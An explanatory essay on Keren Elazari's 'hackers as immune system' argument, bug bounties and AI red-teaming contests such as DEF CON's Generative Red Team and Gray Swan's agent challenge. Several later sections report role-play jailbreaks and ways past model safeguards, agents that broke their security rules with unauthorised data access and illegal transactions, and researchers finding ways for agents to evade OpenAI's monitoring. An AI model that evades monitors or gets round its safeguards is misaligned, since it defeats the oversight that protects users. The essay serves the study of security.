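# Keren Elazari on ethical hackers, bug bounties and red teaming to secure AI systems

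## Elazari's claim that hackers are the internet's immune system

Keren Elazari is an Israeli security analyst at Tel Aviv University, where she studies hackers and their uses. In her best-known work, a TED talk from March 2014, she argued that hackers act as the internet's immune system because they find its weak points and make the people responsible repair them. She has since repeated the claim in talks and interviews.

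Elazari uses the word hacker for people who are curious about technology and good at making it do unexpected things. She prefers the term cybercriminals for those who use the same skills to steal, as she explained in MIT Technology Review's *Keren Elazari on the importance of hackers* (2019). She uses the term friendly hacker for someone who looks for flaws to get them fixed; others say ethical or white-hat hacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working method or program for doing so.

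Elazari has worked with Israeli security firms, government organisations, start-ups and large corporations since 2000, according to Help Net Security's *Thinking outside the code*, a 2024 interview. Before that, she did her military service in a communications security department. On an Intel podcast in late 2021, she recalled that she had to learn there to think like both the red team, which tests a system by playing the attacker, and the blue team, which defends it. Until then she had been much better at finding holes in systems than at building secure ones. She later founded BSidesTLV, a volunteer-run conference in Tel Aviv where researchers present their findings without a sales pitch, and Leading Cyber Ladies, a network that had more than 3,000 members when she described it in The CyberWire's *Keren Elazari on the Hacker Mindset* (2024).

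### The talk and the router

Elazari opened the TED talk with Barnaby Jack, a researcher who found a way to make cash machines dispense money and demonstrated it publicly instead of living off it. In The Singju Post's transcript, she says she shares his belief that "sometimes you have to demo a threat to spark a solution."

Elazari argued that hackers cannot leave a broken thing alone and will either exploit it or try to change it. In her view, fighting all of them blindly means fighting a power that nobody controls, and it harms innovation and the free flow of knowledge. Because companies often ignore a weakness until someone forces them to look, she concluded that society is better off working with the hackers who are willing to show what is broken. She granted that many hackers are unwilling to do this. She put the yearly losses from fraud, malware and identity theft in the billions of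 dollars, and said that hackers in general sometimes "make us sick".

Much of the talk concerns politics, including the activist group Telecomix, which opened 300 dial-up lines for Egyptians when Hosni Mubarak's government cut off the internet in 2011. That part does little to support the claim about repair, which rests mainly on two cases. In one, a Palestinian hacker called Khalil found a serious privacy flaw in Facebook and tried to report it. Nobody acknowledged the report, so he used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's wall. Facebook fixed the bug but refused him a reward because he had not reported it properly. Other hackers then raised more than $13,000 for him.

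In the other case, Kyle Lovett, a security researcher, discovered that anyone on the internet could download documents without a password from hard drives plugged into certain models of wireless router. He told the manufacturer, which ignored him. Then a group of hackers got into people's files, stole nothing, and left a note explaining the problem. Elazari said they broke the law but also forced the company to fix its product.

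She did not name the company, but Guru3D's *Asus settles FTC charges on router security* makes clear that it was ASUS. The case later went to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose account is more complicated than hers. In June 2013 a researcher, very likely Lovett, announced publicly that more than 15,000 ASUS routers were open in this way, and said that he had already contacted the company. In November, when his count had reached 25,000, he wrote to ASUS again and suggested warning customers while they set up the device. According to the complaint quoted in Techdirt's *FTC Dings ASUS For Selling 'Secure' Routers*, ASUS took no action until February 2014, after the hackers had left their notes.

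The notes may not fully explain ASUS's response. According to the FTC, ASUS began to pay attention to one of the two faulty storage services only after a large European retailer pleaded with it. A patch did not settle the matter either, because ASUS had not told customers about its security updates, and for more than a year the router's update tool wrongly reported that they had the latest software. The 2016 settlement required ASUS to notify owners of future updates and to offer them direct messages, such as email.

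The hackers were also less friendly than they sound in the talk. They published the internet addresses of 12,937 vulnerable routers, according to everything RF's *ASUS settles FTC complaint alleging that routers permitted easy hacking*. This gave any thief a list of targets. One customer told the FTC that identity thieves had used tax returns from an exposed drive, though nothing in the FTC's account links that theft to the list.

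### How a report becomes a repair

In both of Elazari's cases, the stunt worked after the polite report had failed. An organisation sets up a vulnerability disclosure programme to make such stunts unnecessary, publishing a channel and rules for outsiders who report flaws. If it pays for valid reports, the programme is a bug bounty. Elazari tends to use the two names interchangeably, though many disclosure programmes pay nothing.

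Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounties in 2013 and then helped the Pentagon start its own, explained how bounties work in Wittes, Moussouris and Patja's *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024). The organisation first sets a scope, which defines the products outsiders may test and the limits they must respect. A well-chosen scope can lead researchers to report bugs sooner. Before 2013, researchers who found bugs in test versions of Internet Explorer waited until the final release to report them, because Microsoft gave public credit only in its security bulletins and issued none for test versions. When Microsoft offered a bounty for bugs in the test version, researchers reported them earlier.

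Next, the hacker has to reach someone at the company. Elazari recommends a file called security.txt, which a company places on its website to tell researchers whom to contact, and ISO 29147, an international standard for handling reports. Moussouris had stumbled on a bug in Clubhouse, an audio chat app, that let her stay in a conversation unseen, listening and talking, while no moderator could remove her. Without such measures in place, it took her several weeks to find someone at the company to tell.

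Someone must triage each report by checking that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. Many companies hand this job to a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which Moussouris describes as a ticketing system with payment built in. The platform's staff pass valid reports to the company, whose engineers write the fix. At Clubhouse, the patch stopped Moussouris's own trick, which needed two phones. She said only that the flaw appeared to be mitigated, because she had not built a tool to attack the server directly.

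The reward goes to the first person to report a flaw, and anyone who reports it later usually gets nothing. Some companies offer rewards other than cash. United Airlines gives air miles, and Tesla gives its best hackers one of only 20 commemorative coins.

Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. Platforms typically make hackers promise not to disclose a flaw until the company has fixed it. Moussouris refused to report through Clubhouse's bounty for that reason. When she later wrote about the bug, other people told her they had reported it too, some nearly a year earlier, and that the company had ignored them.

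### Elazari's evidence

Elazari studied bounties at Tel Aviv University in a project called *What's the Value of Bug Bounty Programs?* She set out to build an economic model covering five kinds of value, according to Tel Aviv University's page on the project:

- financial, such as cheaper discovery of bugs
- organisational, such as a new source of recruits
- reputational
- technological, meaning effects on product development
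- legal, such as lower premiums for cyber insurance

Elazari said on the Intel podcast that the research had shown "incredible value". Companies paid little relative to the number and severity of the flaws they learned about, and both they and the hackers gained in reputation.

She gave no figures. Neither the university's project page nor the entry in the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center's *Funded Research* lists any findings, and Elazari does not appear to have published a paper reporting them. Readers therefore have no way to check her conclusion, though it may well be right.

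Other researchers at the university have also studied bug bounties. In *The simple economics of an external shock to a bug bounty platform* (2024), Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues found that reports rose on one platform when COVID-19 brought in many new hackers. They also concluded that many more distinct flaws would have been found if more companies had joined at the same time. If so, the platform was limited more by the number of companies willing to receive reports than by the number of friendly hackers.

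Elazari told The CyberWire that more than a million friendly hackers take part in bounty and disclosure programmes. She had earlier credited the figure to the platforms, and it probably counts everyone who has signed up, a much larger group than those who regularly find anything. She also counted 17 bounty programmes in 2024 among the top 50 firms on a list that Help Net Security calls both the "Fortune 500" and the "Forbes 500". Most were in technology and communications. So about two thirds of those 50 firms had no bounty programme ten years after her talk.

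Elazari argues that outsiders find flaws that well-paid staff miss because people inside an organisation share its blind spots and habits of thought. An outsider, she says, sees "things that even the best in-house security talent can miss", and she takes each year's bug reports as proof. The reports do show that outsiders find flaws insiders left behind. But a bounty can only turn up such flaws, because staff fix the ones they catch before anyone outside can see them. The reports therefore cannot show whether outsiders succeed because they think differently or because there are so many of them. The Clubhouse bug suggests that numbers alone can help a lot, since some of the people who found it were ordinary users who had switched phones.

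### How far the comparison goes

An immune system detects intruders, responds to them, and remembers them so it can respond faster next time. Elazari's comparison works best for detection, because many hackers searching independently can examine more than any one security team could.

Hackers mostly can't respond to threats themselves, because usually only the owner can change the faulty code. Reporting a flaw doesn't fix it, as ASUS's customers learned. Duke AI Health's *We Should Agree That Hackers Are the Immune System of the Internet* gives a good counterexample, Marcus Hutchins, whose "kill switch" greatly slowed the WannaCry ransomware and stopped it from locking the data on computers it had already infected.

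In this analogy, memory also depends on the company that owns the system. Moussouris calls each bounty report a "breadcrumb" that should lead a company back to the process that let the mistake through, so that its engineers stop making it. Unlike a body, which learns from infections automatically, a company has to assign people to this work, and she finds that most do not.

Hackers also choose where to look, and money influences their choice. After Google raised its bounties in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious class of bug, it received more high-value reports, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Elazari found bounties most useful for products that face the public, such as websites, phone apps and cars. Systems that outsiders never see don't get this attention, even if they need it.

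The comparison fits hostile hackers less well. In the talk, Elazari described how the Syrian Electronic Army, a group loyal to the Assad government, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced an attack on the White House, after which the Dow Jones index dropped. Immune systems do sometimes attack their own bodies, but autoimmune disease is a malfunction, whereas these hackers acted deliberately.

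Elazari's later wording partly addresses this. In 2014 she said hackers "just might be the immune system". By 2021 she was describing security as a team sport and hoping for a digital immune system in which "hackers play their part" by identifying vulnerabilities. This smaller claim is much easier to defend because it only requires hackers to find problems and leaves the rest of the immune system's work to others.

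### Moussouris's objection

Moussouris doubts that the rest gets done. She told Wittes that many organisations fix bugs reported through bounties one at a time and never look for their common cause, which she calls "bug bounty Botox". Worse, very small companies now use bounties in place of security staff. When she reported her bug, Clubhouse had 10 million users, $100 million in venture capital and a bounty programme, but only five employees, none of them in security.

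Bug reports can overwhelm larger firms too. Before the pandemic, Zoom was already using both major platforms and could not keep up with the valid reports, which then multiplied. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, needed about ten weeks to cut the backlog by 40%. Moussouris also thinks hackers get a poor deal, because someone who does all the work but reports a bug second earns nothing. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens raise a similar worry that bounty hunters are gig workers with little job security.

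Her broadest charge, that a decade of bounties has not made organisations better at security, is a practitioner's judgement, and she says herself that nobody measures the outcomes properly. This lack of good measurement weakens her case a little, and Elazari's at least as much.

Elazari's position offers a partial answer. She recommends bounties as an external part of a company's defences, to catch what its engineers "missed in their own security reviews", so she assumes the company already has engineers reviewing its security. IAPP's *Hackers the new professional class* reports that she has urged companies to hire hackers full-time as well as through bounties. She and Moussouris differ little on the purpose of a bounty.

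Elazari and Moussouris differ on when to start a bug bounty. Asked in 2019 how small organisations could benefit from friendly hackers, Elazari suggested looking first at the bounty platforms. Moussouris first assesses how well such clients already handle security, and generally has to tell them that they are not ready. Zoom's backlog suggests that Moussouris is right, because if a listed company could not keep up with the reports, a start-up with five employees has little chance. The objection applies less to Elazari's more modest suggestion, the security.txt file, which costs almost nothing and does not attract large numbers of paid reports, though someone still has to read the messages that arrive.

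## How Elazari extends the claim to AI systems

Elazari often talks about AI, but mostly about how criminals use it and how companies should respond. She has said much less about friendly hackers testing AI models for flaws. The most direct statement of that idea comes from an advertisement for her talks, an undated web page titled *Keren Elazari* from the speakers' bureau National Speakers. The bureau writes that she thinks friendly hackers "could be the unsung heroes" who find and fix "bugs" in complex algorithms and machine-learning models. Leading Authorities, another bureau, uses the same sentence, so both probably copied it from text that Elazari or her agents supplied.

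Elazari may not say much about this claim in the talks themselves. Premium Speakers, a third bureau, uses the opening lines of the same abstract to advertise a talk on AI, cybersecurity and "the Technology of Tomorrow". She gave a talk with almost that title in 2024. According to Nasuni's transcript, *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Technology of Tomorrow*, she recommended friendly hackers only in general terms, as people who can help a company understand what is happening, and did not mention flaws in AI models.

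She came closest to the claim in her own words in February 2026, when she told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that as people rely on AI to create technology, "we're going to need more human hackers" who understand what that technology does. She feared that people who let AI build everything would lose the ability to understand what it builds. This is an argument for inspecting what AI produces, such as a website's code, which a hacker could do without testing the model that wrote it.

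Elazari does not appear to have commented publicly on bug bounties for AI models or on the Generative Red Team (GRT) exercises, in which people attending the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas test language models. AI Village, which organises the exercises, does say it wants more people with a "hacker mindset" to assess machine learning, though. DEF CON's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* cites *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, an article by Amit Elazari, a different person with the same surname.

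### Her remarks in 2024

In 2024 Elazari discussed AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. Abnormal AI's *A Vision for a New Era of Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes her January keynote, in which she listed language models made for criminals, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. In March she said on a CyberWire podcast hosted by Microsoft's Ann Johnson that she was researching how criminals create and use such models.

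Elazari was skeptical of the criminals' advertising. In the talk that Nasuni published, she said it was still unclear whether WormGPT could write malware or run a phishing campaign, although its makers were charging a subscription. She suggested that they might be cheating less technical criminals. By contrast, Abnormal AI, which sells email security, wrote that WormGPT's fraudulent emails were indistinguishable from real ones. Elazari took Predator AI more seriously. That program scans for badly configured cloud services and then attacks them.

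On the podcast, Elazari worried most about trust. Many countries were about to hold elections, and she expected fake videos, phone calls and apps to undermine voters' confidence in what they saw and heard. She was less concerned about the quality of the fakes than about the lack of widely used detection tools, because imperfect fakes were already fooling people. Fake audio especially worried her, since a phone call can reach people who never watch videos online.

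Elazari was optimistic about AI that helps security analysts. An analyst could ask in plain English whether the company was exposed to a particular vulnerability, and a language model would break the question into steps and query the company's scanning tools. She expected this to let firms hire people with less experience. She had seen only a proposed design for such a system, "not quite a demonstration".

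### A time machine and a distraction

Elazari was more sceptical by the summer of 2026, when she spoke to Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio. In Illumio's *Hackers Don't Break In. They Log In*, she calls AI a "time machine" for attackers because it lets them do in days or hours what used to take weeks or months. But she calls the excitement over each new model's hacking abilities "a major distraction" from stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

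She explained this with her own work. When a client hires her to break in, she first looks for an employee's login, which she may get by deceiving someone. She attacks a public-facing system only after about three easier routes have failed. Writing a new exploit wastes money and time, and the client's security tools are more likely to notice it. She also cited Verizon's yearly study of security incidents, saying that more than 80% of attacks on web applications involve misused credentials. Later she said that fixing identity checks could remove at least 20% of the ways attackers first get in. The second figure is lower, presumably because it covers every kind of attack.

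These two claims are in tension. Elazari said that AI has shortened both reconnaissance and the building of attack tools. If so, new exploits are becoming easier to develop, which weakens one reason for attackers to prefer passwords. Her point about detection still stands, since an intruder with a real employee's login looks like that employee. Her figures also come from past incidents, so they are weak evidence of what attackers can do with models released a few months ago.

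Elazari also argued that people remain essential to cybercrime. Nandakumara asked her about Jade Puffer, ransomware that used a language model to carry out an entire attack with almost no human involvement. Elazari was not surprised, and said criminals still have to choose victims and launder the money.

That answer fits less well with another case he raised, a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This was probably the break-in that *משפיען ה-AI חושף* (Yossi Hatoni, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's "rogue agents". If so, it did not depend on a criminal choosing a victim or wanting money. *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down* (Constantin, 2026) describes one AI tool finding security holes to fix and another using such holes to break in, within days of each other. Such new abilities deserve attention even if most intruders still log in with stolen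 passwords.

Elazari urged managers to give their staff five days at DEF CON, in the areas devoted to red teaming and attackers' methods. She thought it short-sighted to refuse this while spending heavily on AI products. She wanted the staff to learn from hackers how attackers use AI and bring that way of thinking back to work, but she did not suggest that they test any models there.

### Flaws in AI systems that she has described

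Elazari has described several flaws in AI systems, mostly in the software around the model. One involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many users changed a network address in the settings without understanding it and opened the agent to the whole internet. A couple of weeks before the Illumio interview, Elazari scanned for exposed installations and still found thousands. This is typical work for a friendly hacker, although she did not say whether she had warned anyone.

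She also praised an attack security researchers demonstrated on Hugging Face. Developers often share models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, and the researchers found a way to hide it from the scanner. Elazari compared this to older attacks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because attackers go wherever developers download things they trust.

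Two of her other examples are closer to flaws in the models themselves. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that state-backed attackers had used role-play to get its coding tool to help them attack several organisations. Elazari cited the case to show how AI speeds up attacks, and was "willing to bet" that many such attacks still began with ordinary stolen access. But the role-play also got round the model's safeguards, which is what a red team would try to do. In another talk abstract on the Premium Speakers page, she describes malware that tried to use programmers' own AI assistants to steal their secrets.

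Elazari has given one reason for people to do some of this checking. Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's output, and she objected that this leads to "turtles all the way down", since each checking model needs another to check it. Somebody eventually has to compare the answers with reality. She was discussing security tools, but the point applies equally to a developer that uses one model to test another.

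### The argument step by step

Elazari has never set out the full case for opening AI models to friendly hackers, but it can be put together from her comments on ordinary software, the bureaus' description of her views, and some inference.

| Step | What Elazari has said |
|---|---|
| Complex systems have flaws that their makers miss. | She says this about ordinary software, on The CyberWire. |
| AI models are complex systems of this kind. | National Speakers attributes this view to her. Her own examples support it, but she does not state it. |
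| Outsiders will report flaws if they have a channel and a reward. | She says this about ordinary software. Its extension to AI is an inference. |
| So AI developers should open their models to outside testers. | This is an inference. |

Elazari would probably accept every step of this argument, but citing her as an advocate of bounties for AI models overstates what she has said.

The idea that makers miss flaws may be even more plausible for AI models than for ordinary software. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so its developers can test only a tiny share of what users will type. They also cannot find every fault by reading the code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training.

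For the same reason, it is harder to "rectify" a model. If a router lets people open files without a password, an engineer can correct the faulty check. The developer of a language model usually has to train it further or add a filter, and a slightly different request may still get through. Outside hackers can't do either to a model that runs on the company's servers, so the developer has to do the "rectifying" in the bureaus' description, as ASUS had to.

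Outsiders and developers also need to agree on what counts as a bug. A router that gives strangers a customer's tax returns clearly has one, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should write a violent story or answer a question about poisons. One workable definition of a model flaw is repeatable behavior that departs from what the developer says the model does or allows. A tester can then show that a report is valid without first settling what the model ought to do. The weakness of this definition is that a model will have few flaws if its developer promises little.

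The step about channels and rewards is the least certain to apply to AI systems. Hackers on bounty platforms signed up mainly to look for security holes. Some will be good at tricking a chatbot, but it may take a doctor to notice that its advice about a drug is wrong, and doctors do not usually join these platforms.

### Whether "basics first" undercuts the case

In 2026, Elazari told Illumio that she wanted some "security ABCs before we talk about security AI", and that AI was not part of the ABCs. Her list was identity, visibility and containment. A company should know who is logging in and what systems it has, and divide its network so that an intruder in one system cannot easily reach the others. This advice could seem to weaken the case for testing AI models at all.

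Elazari had given most of this advice before. In March 2024 she told small businesses to require a second proof of identity at login, and she stressed visibility in the talk that Nasuni published. In *The Future of Cybersecurity*, Brady (2024) reports that she recommended both better "cyber hygiene" and the use of AI for defence that September. So her advice on passwords was not a turn away from testing models.

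The advice is also meant mainly for organisations that use AI, such as banks and retailers. A bank that has not secured its logins should do that first, and it usually cannot retrain a chatbot it rents from someone else. For the chatbot's developer, however, the model is the product, and the public uses it every day. Elazari has found bounties most useful for public-facing products, so her general view of bounties supports outside testing for such a company.

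If attackers mostly use stolen passwords, friendly hackers might prevent more break-ins if they spent their time looking for exposed logins instead of trying to trick chatbots. But an AI model can do harm without a break-in, for example by giving someone dangerous medical advice, and better passwords would not prevent that.

Containment is a harder problem for the case because it partly protects a company even against flaws that nobody has found. The company assumes someone will eventually fool its AI agent, so it gives the agent access to very little. A bounty helps only after someone has reported a flaw and the developer has fixed it. For agents that can open files or send money, containment should probably come first, as Elazari's advice implies. Outside testers have more to offer against a chatbot's false or dangerous answers, where containment does much less because the harm comes from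 what the user reads.

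## What public red-teaming events have found in AI models

AI Village's Generative Red Team exercises, which began in 2023, are a fairly direct test of the idea that outsiders find flaws developers miss.

### Why one bad answer proves little

The router in Elazari's talk gave strangers its owner's files whenever they asked. A language model is less consistent because it usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded AI Village, rejects the common description of AI as a black box. "It's more like chaos," he said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

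Developers also tolerate some errors. They describe a model's intended use, tested behaviour and known limits in a document called a model card. The card at GRT-2, the 2024 exercise, included a promise that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, according to a participant who wrote about the event for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Suppose a tester puts 20 such questions to a model that refuses them exactly 95% of the time, as promised. If the answers are independent, the tester still has a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Five or more bad answers would be good evidence of a flaw, because they would occur in only about one in 400 such tests. By contrast, someone who finds a hole in a website can often prove it with a single demonstration.

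It can be hard to tell a tolerated error from a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on GRT-2, gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had exploited a vulnerability, and the fake citations could have been part of the model's normal error rate or a sign of something worse. Even a proven flaw is hard to repair. Fortune (2023) reported during the first exercise that fixing the models would take time and millions of dollars.

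### GRT-1: 21 tasks in 50 minutes

Cattell got the idea in 2022, when visitors to his stand at DEF CON enjoyed breaking image generators. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he writes that a few companies were interested until ChatGPT came out that November. People then began posting its harmful answers online, and the companies' lawyers and press officers saw AI Village as more of the same. The organisers had given up by the end of January 2023. A trial with community college students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back.

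GRT-1 took place that August. AI Village ran it with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, and SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI provided the testing platform. Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a place. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had worked and earned points for each one the judges accepted. The top three each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

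The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. A press release on Business Wire rounded the message count up to "more than" 165,000. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations, and the judges accepted 2,702.

Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives that last number as 15.5% of all conversations. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) calls it the number of submissions, which leaves out the rejected ones. The judges accepted about 42% of submissions, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%.

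The organisers published their report in April 2024. The Washington Post took these success rates from it:

| What participants tried to get from the model | Share of submissions the judges accepted |
|---|---|
| Faulty arithmetic | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden card number, or administrator rights on a fictitious firm's network | More than half |
| False statements about the law | 45% |
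| Unequal treatment of groups through overcorrection for bias | 40% |
| A claim that some groups of people are worth less than others | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so these figures are not the rates at which the models failed. The 76% means that judges accepted about three-quarters of the arithmetic submissions. According to the part of the report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some models had little safety training while others came with extra layers of protection. The published data does not show which company's model gave which answer.

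The judges did not always agree. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought this referred only to the profession's usefulness to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, thought the model was ranking people. At a trial in July, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

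The most useful finding was that the models tended to accept a false belief in a question and add more falsehoods. Ordinary users who tell a chatbot their opinions may therefore steer it towards the answer they want without meaning to. Chowdhury suggested that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions. The report was more reassuring about aggressive users, because the models mostly matched their tone and did not make them more extreme.

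Some participants drew on knowledge that a company's testers might lack. Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing segregation laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German, his native language, than in English. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company cannot do red teaming on this scale internally and needs people from different backgrounds.

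These examples show that a varied crowd notices different things, but they don't show that the developers had missed them. The organisers chose the 21 tasks in advance, so participants were mostly looking for known kinds of failure. AI Village concedes in *Generative Red Team 3* that GRT-1 "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws".

### GRT-2: testing the model card

In August 2024 the organisers dropped the fixed tasks and asked participants to find behaviour that contradicted the model card for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately put exaggerated claims in the card, including that OLMo could support all common uses of a language model.

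Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues say that participants received $7,400 of the $10,000 available, but *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's report on that year's conference, says $7,850 went to 48 people.

Staff from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card. The system logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

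To keep people interested, the judges added a $50 bounty for interesting single examples and kept the $500 bounty for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many single examples of getting past the safeguards that the judges stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer disliked the stricter rule but learned to collect better evidence, and earned $2,350.

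The participant who wrote for CSET won the prize for the best single submission. OLMo's model card did not specify whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The participant used 20 prompts to show that it would give such advice, get the law wrong and describe legal documents that did not exist. The judges added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

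The Allen Institute knew about this risk. Another of its documents, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. But the card did not mention the risk, and the safeguards did not stop the model. The card's exaggerated claims also made flaws easier to find than they would have been with an accurate card.

Two other results are better evidence that outsiders help. First, participants got past the safeguards in ways that OLMo's safety programme had not accounted for. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many ways, and they were partly judging their own work, since they include Cattell and Allen Institute staff.

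Second, the reports led the judges to a mistake in how the event had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. The judges had expected a stricter setting. This mistake was much more like an ordinary bug, because an engineer could replace the instruction with an automatic refusal. But it was in the event's own setup, so finding it did not necessarily protect anyone using OLMo elsewhere.

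### GRT-3 and later contests

Through GRT-2, AI Village also found that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty and could give false assurance about a model. Developers use evaluations, which are sets of prompts combined with code that checks the answers, to measure a model. AI Village therefore planned to pay participants in GRT-3, at DEF CON in August 2025, for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations. It also hoped to produce findings that companies could use more easily, because the first two exercises had delivered theirs in formats that were difficult to use at scale.

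AI Village does not appear to have published any results from GRT-3. In September 2026 its website still had an invitation to sign up for an online version "in about a month".

Other organisers have run larger contests. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested 22 models working as agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Nearly 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to make the agents misbehave and succeeded about 62,000 times. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, every system broke its own security rules, and the failures included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions.

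That is a success rate of only about 3.4%, but at that rate an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because some models and tasks were surely harder than others. The organisers had chosen 44 harmful behaviours in advance, so the contest, like GRT-1, was better at measuring known kinds of failure than at finding new ones. Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

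A smaller result from Singapore may better show what a varied crowd can add. IMDA (2026), the country's media and technology regulator, compared attempts to get protected information out of an AI system in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The attempt in English took just over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed, while the first technique tried in Khmer worked immediately. IMDA suggested that the system might handle Khmer less well because it was trained on less Khmer text.

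GRT-2 could easily have missed a flaw like this, because multilingual participants are of limited use if the judges can't read their reports. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

### Cattell's criticism

Cattell has criticised AI red teaming more harshly than most outsiders. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, reproduced in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, he called GRT-1 "misnamed" and admitted that he too was abusing the term "red teaming". He argued that much of what people call AI red teaming has no adversary, because it tests for bias or tries to stop models from saying things that would embarrass a company.

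Cattell went further in the *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON's organisers and the University of Chicago published in February 2025. Its chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". He argues that the public cannot properly red-team a model unless its documentation explains what the model is supposed to do. Evaluations test for known problems, while red teaming should look for unknown ones. Even the largest companies cannot afford to test every use, so a small team will always overlook something.

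The Almanack's policy section adds that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Cattell wants developers to first state what a model is for and what it must not do. He then wants them to agree on standard formats for evaluations and set up disclosure programmes that accept reports about faulty evaluations as well as faulty models. A report would need statistical evidence that the safeguards were too easy to beat. He does not expect anyone to build an unbreakable model, and writes that the aim is to make any break "expensive and short lived".

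This remedy mostly supports Elazari's case. She recommends disclosure programmes and bounties for ordinary software, and Cattell wants to adapt them to AI. He also thinks GRT-2's participants wrote better evaluations for security topics than the existing ones. He objects to poor documentation and poorly defined testing, and a bounty programme that fixed neither would not satisfy him.

The Almanack's policy advice is harder to reconcile with her view. It recommends that developers move beyond "penetrate and patch", the habit of finding holes and fixing them one by one, and design secure systems from the start. The immune system she describes works mainly by finding and patching holes. She need not disagree with the advice, since she treats bounties as a supplement to engineers' own reviews, but it leaves hackers a smaller part in making AI secure than the speakers' bureaus give them.

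### What embedded evaluators can reach

GRT-2's participants could see that harmful answers were getting through, but not how WildGuard and OLMo were connected, so only people with inside access could find the cause. In late 2026, two leading AI companies announced that they were giving a few vetted outsiders this kind of access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information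 and ask them to delay publication.

For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers with inside access spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI has since said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

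A crowd at DEF CON could not have found any of this by talking to a public chatbot. When AI Village announced GRT-3, it argued that a large crowd can find problems better than a few experts. That is plausible for a public product, which many people can test in many ways, but not for a company's training runs or unreleased models.

Embedded evaluators have the opposite weakness, because a team of six cannot speak every language, know the history of Oklahoma, or make 1.8 million attempts by hand. They also need the company's permission to stay. After months inside, they might begin to share the staff's blind spots, which are why Elazari wants outsiders.

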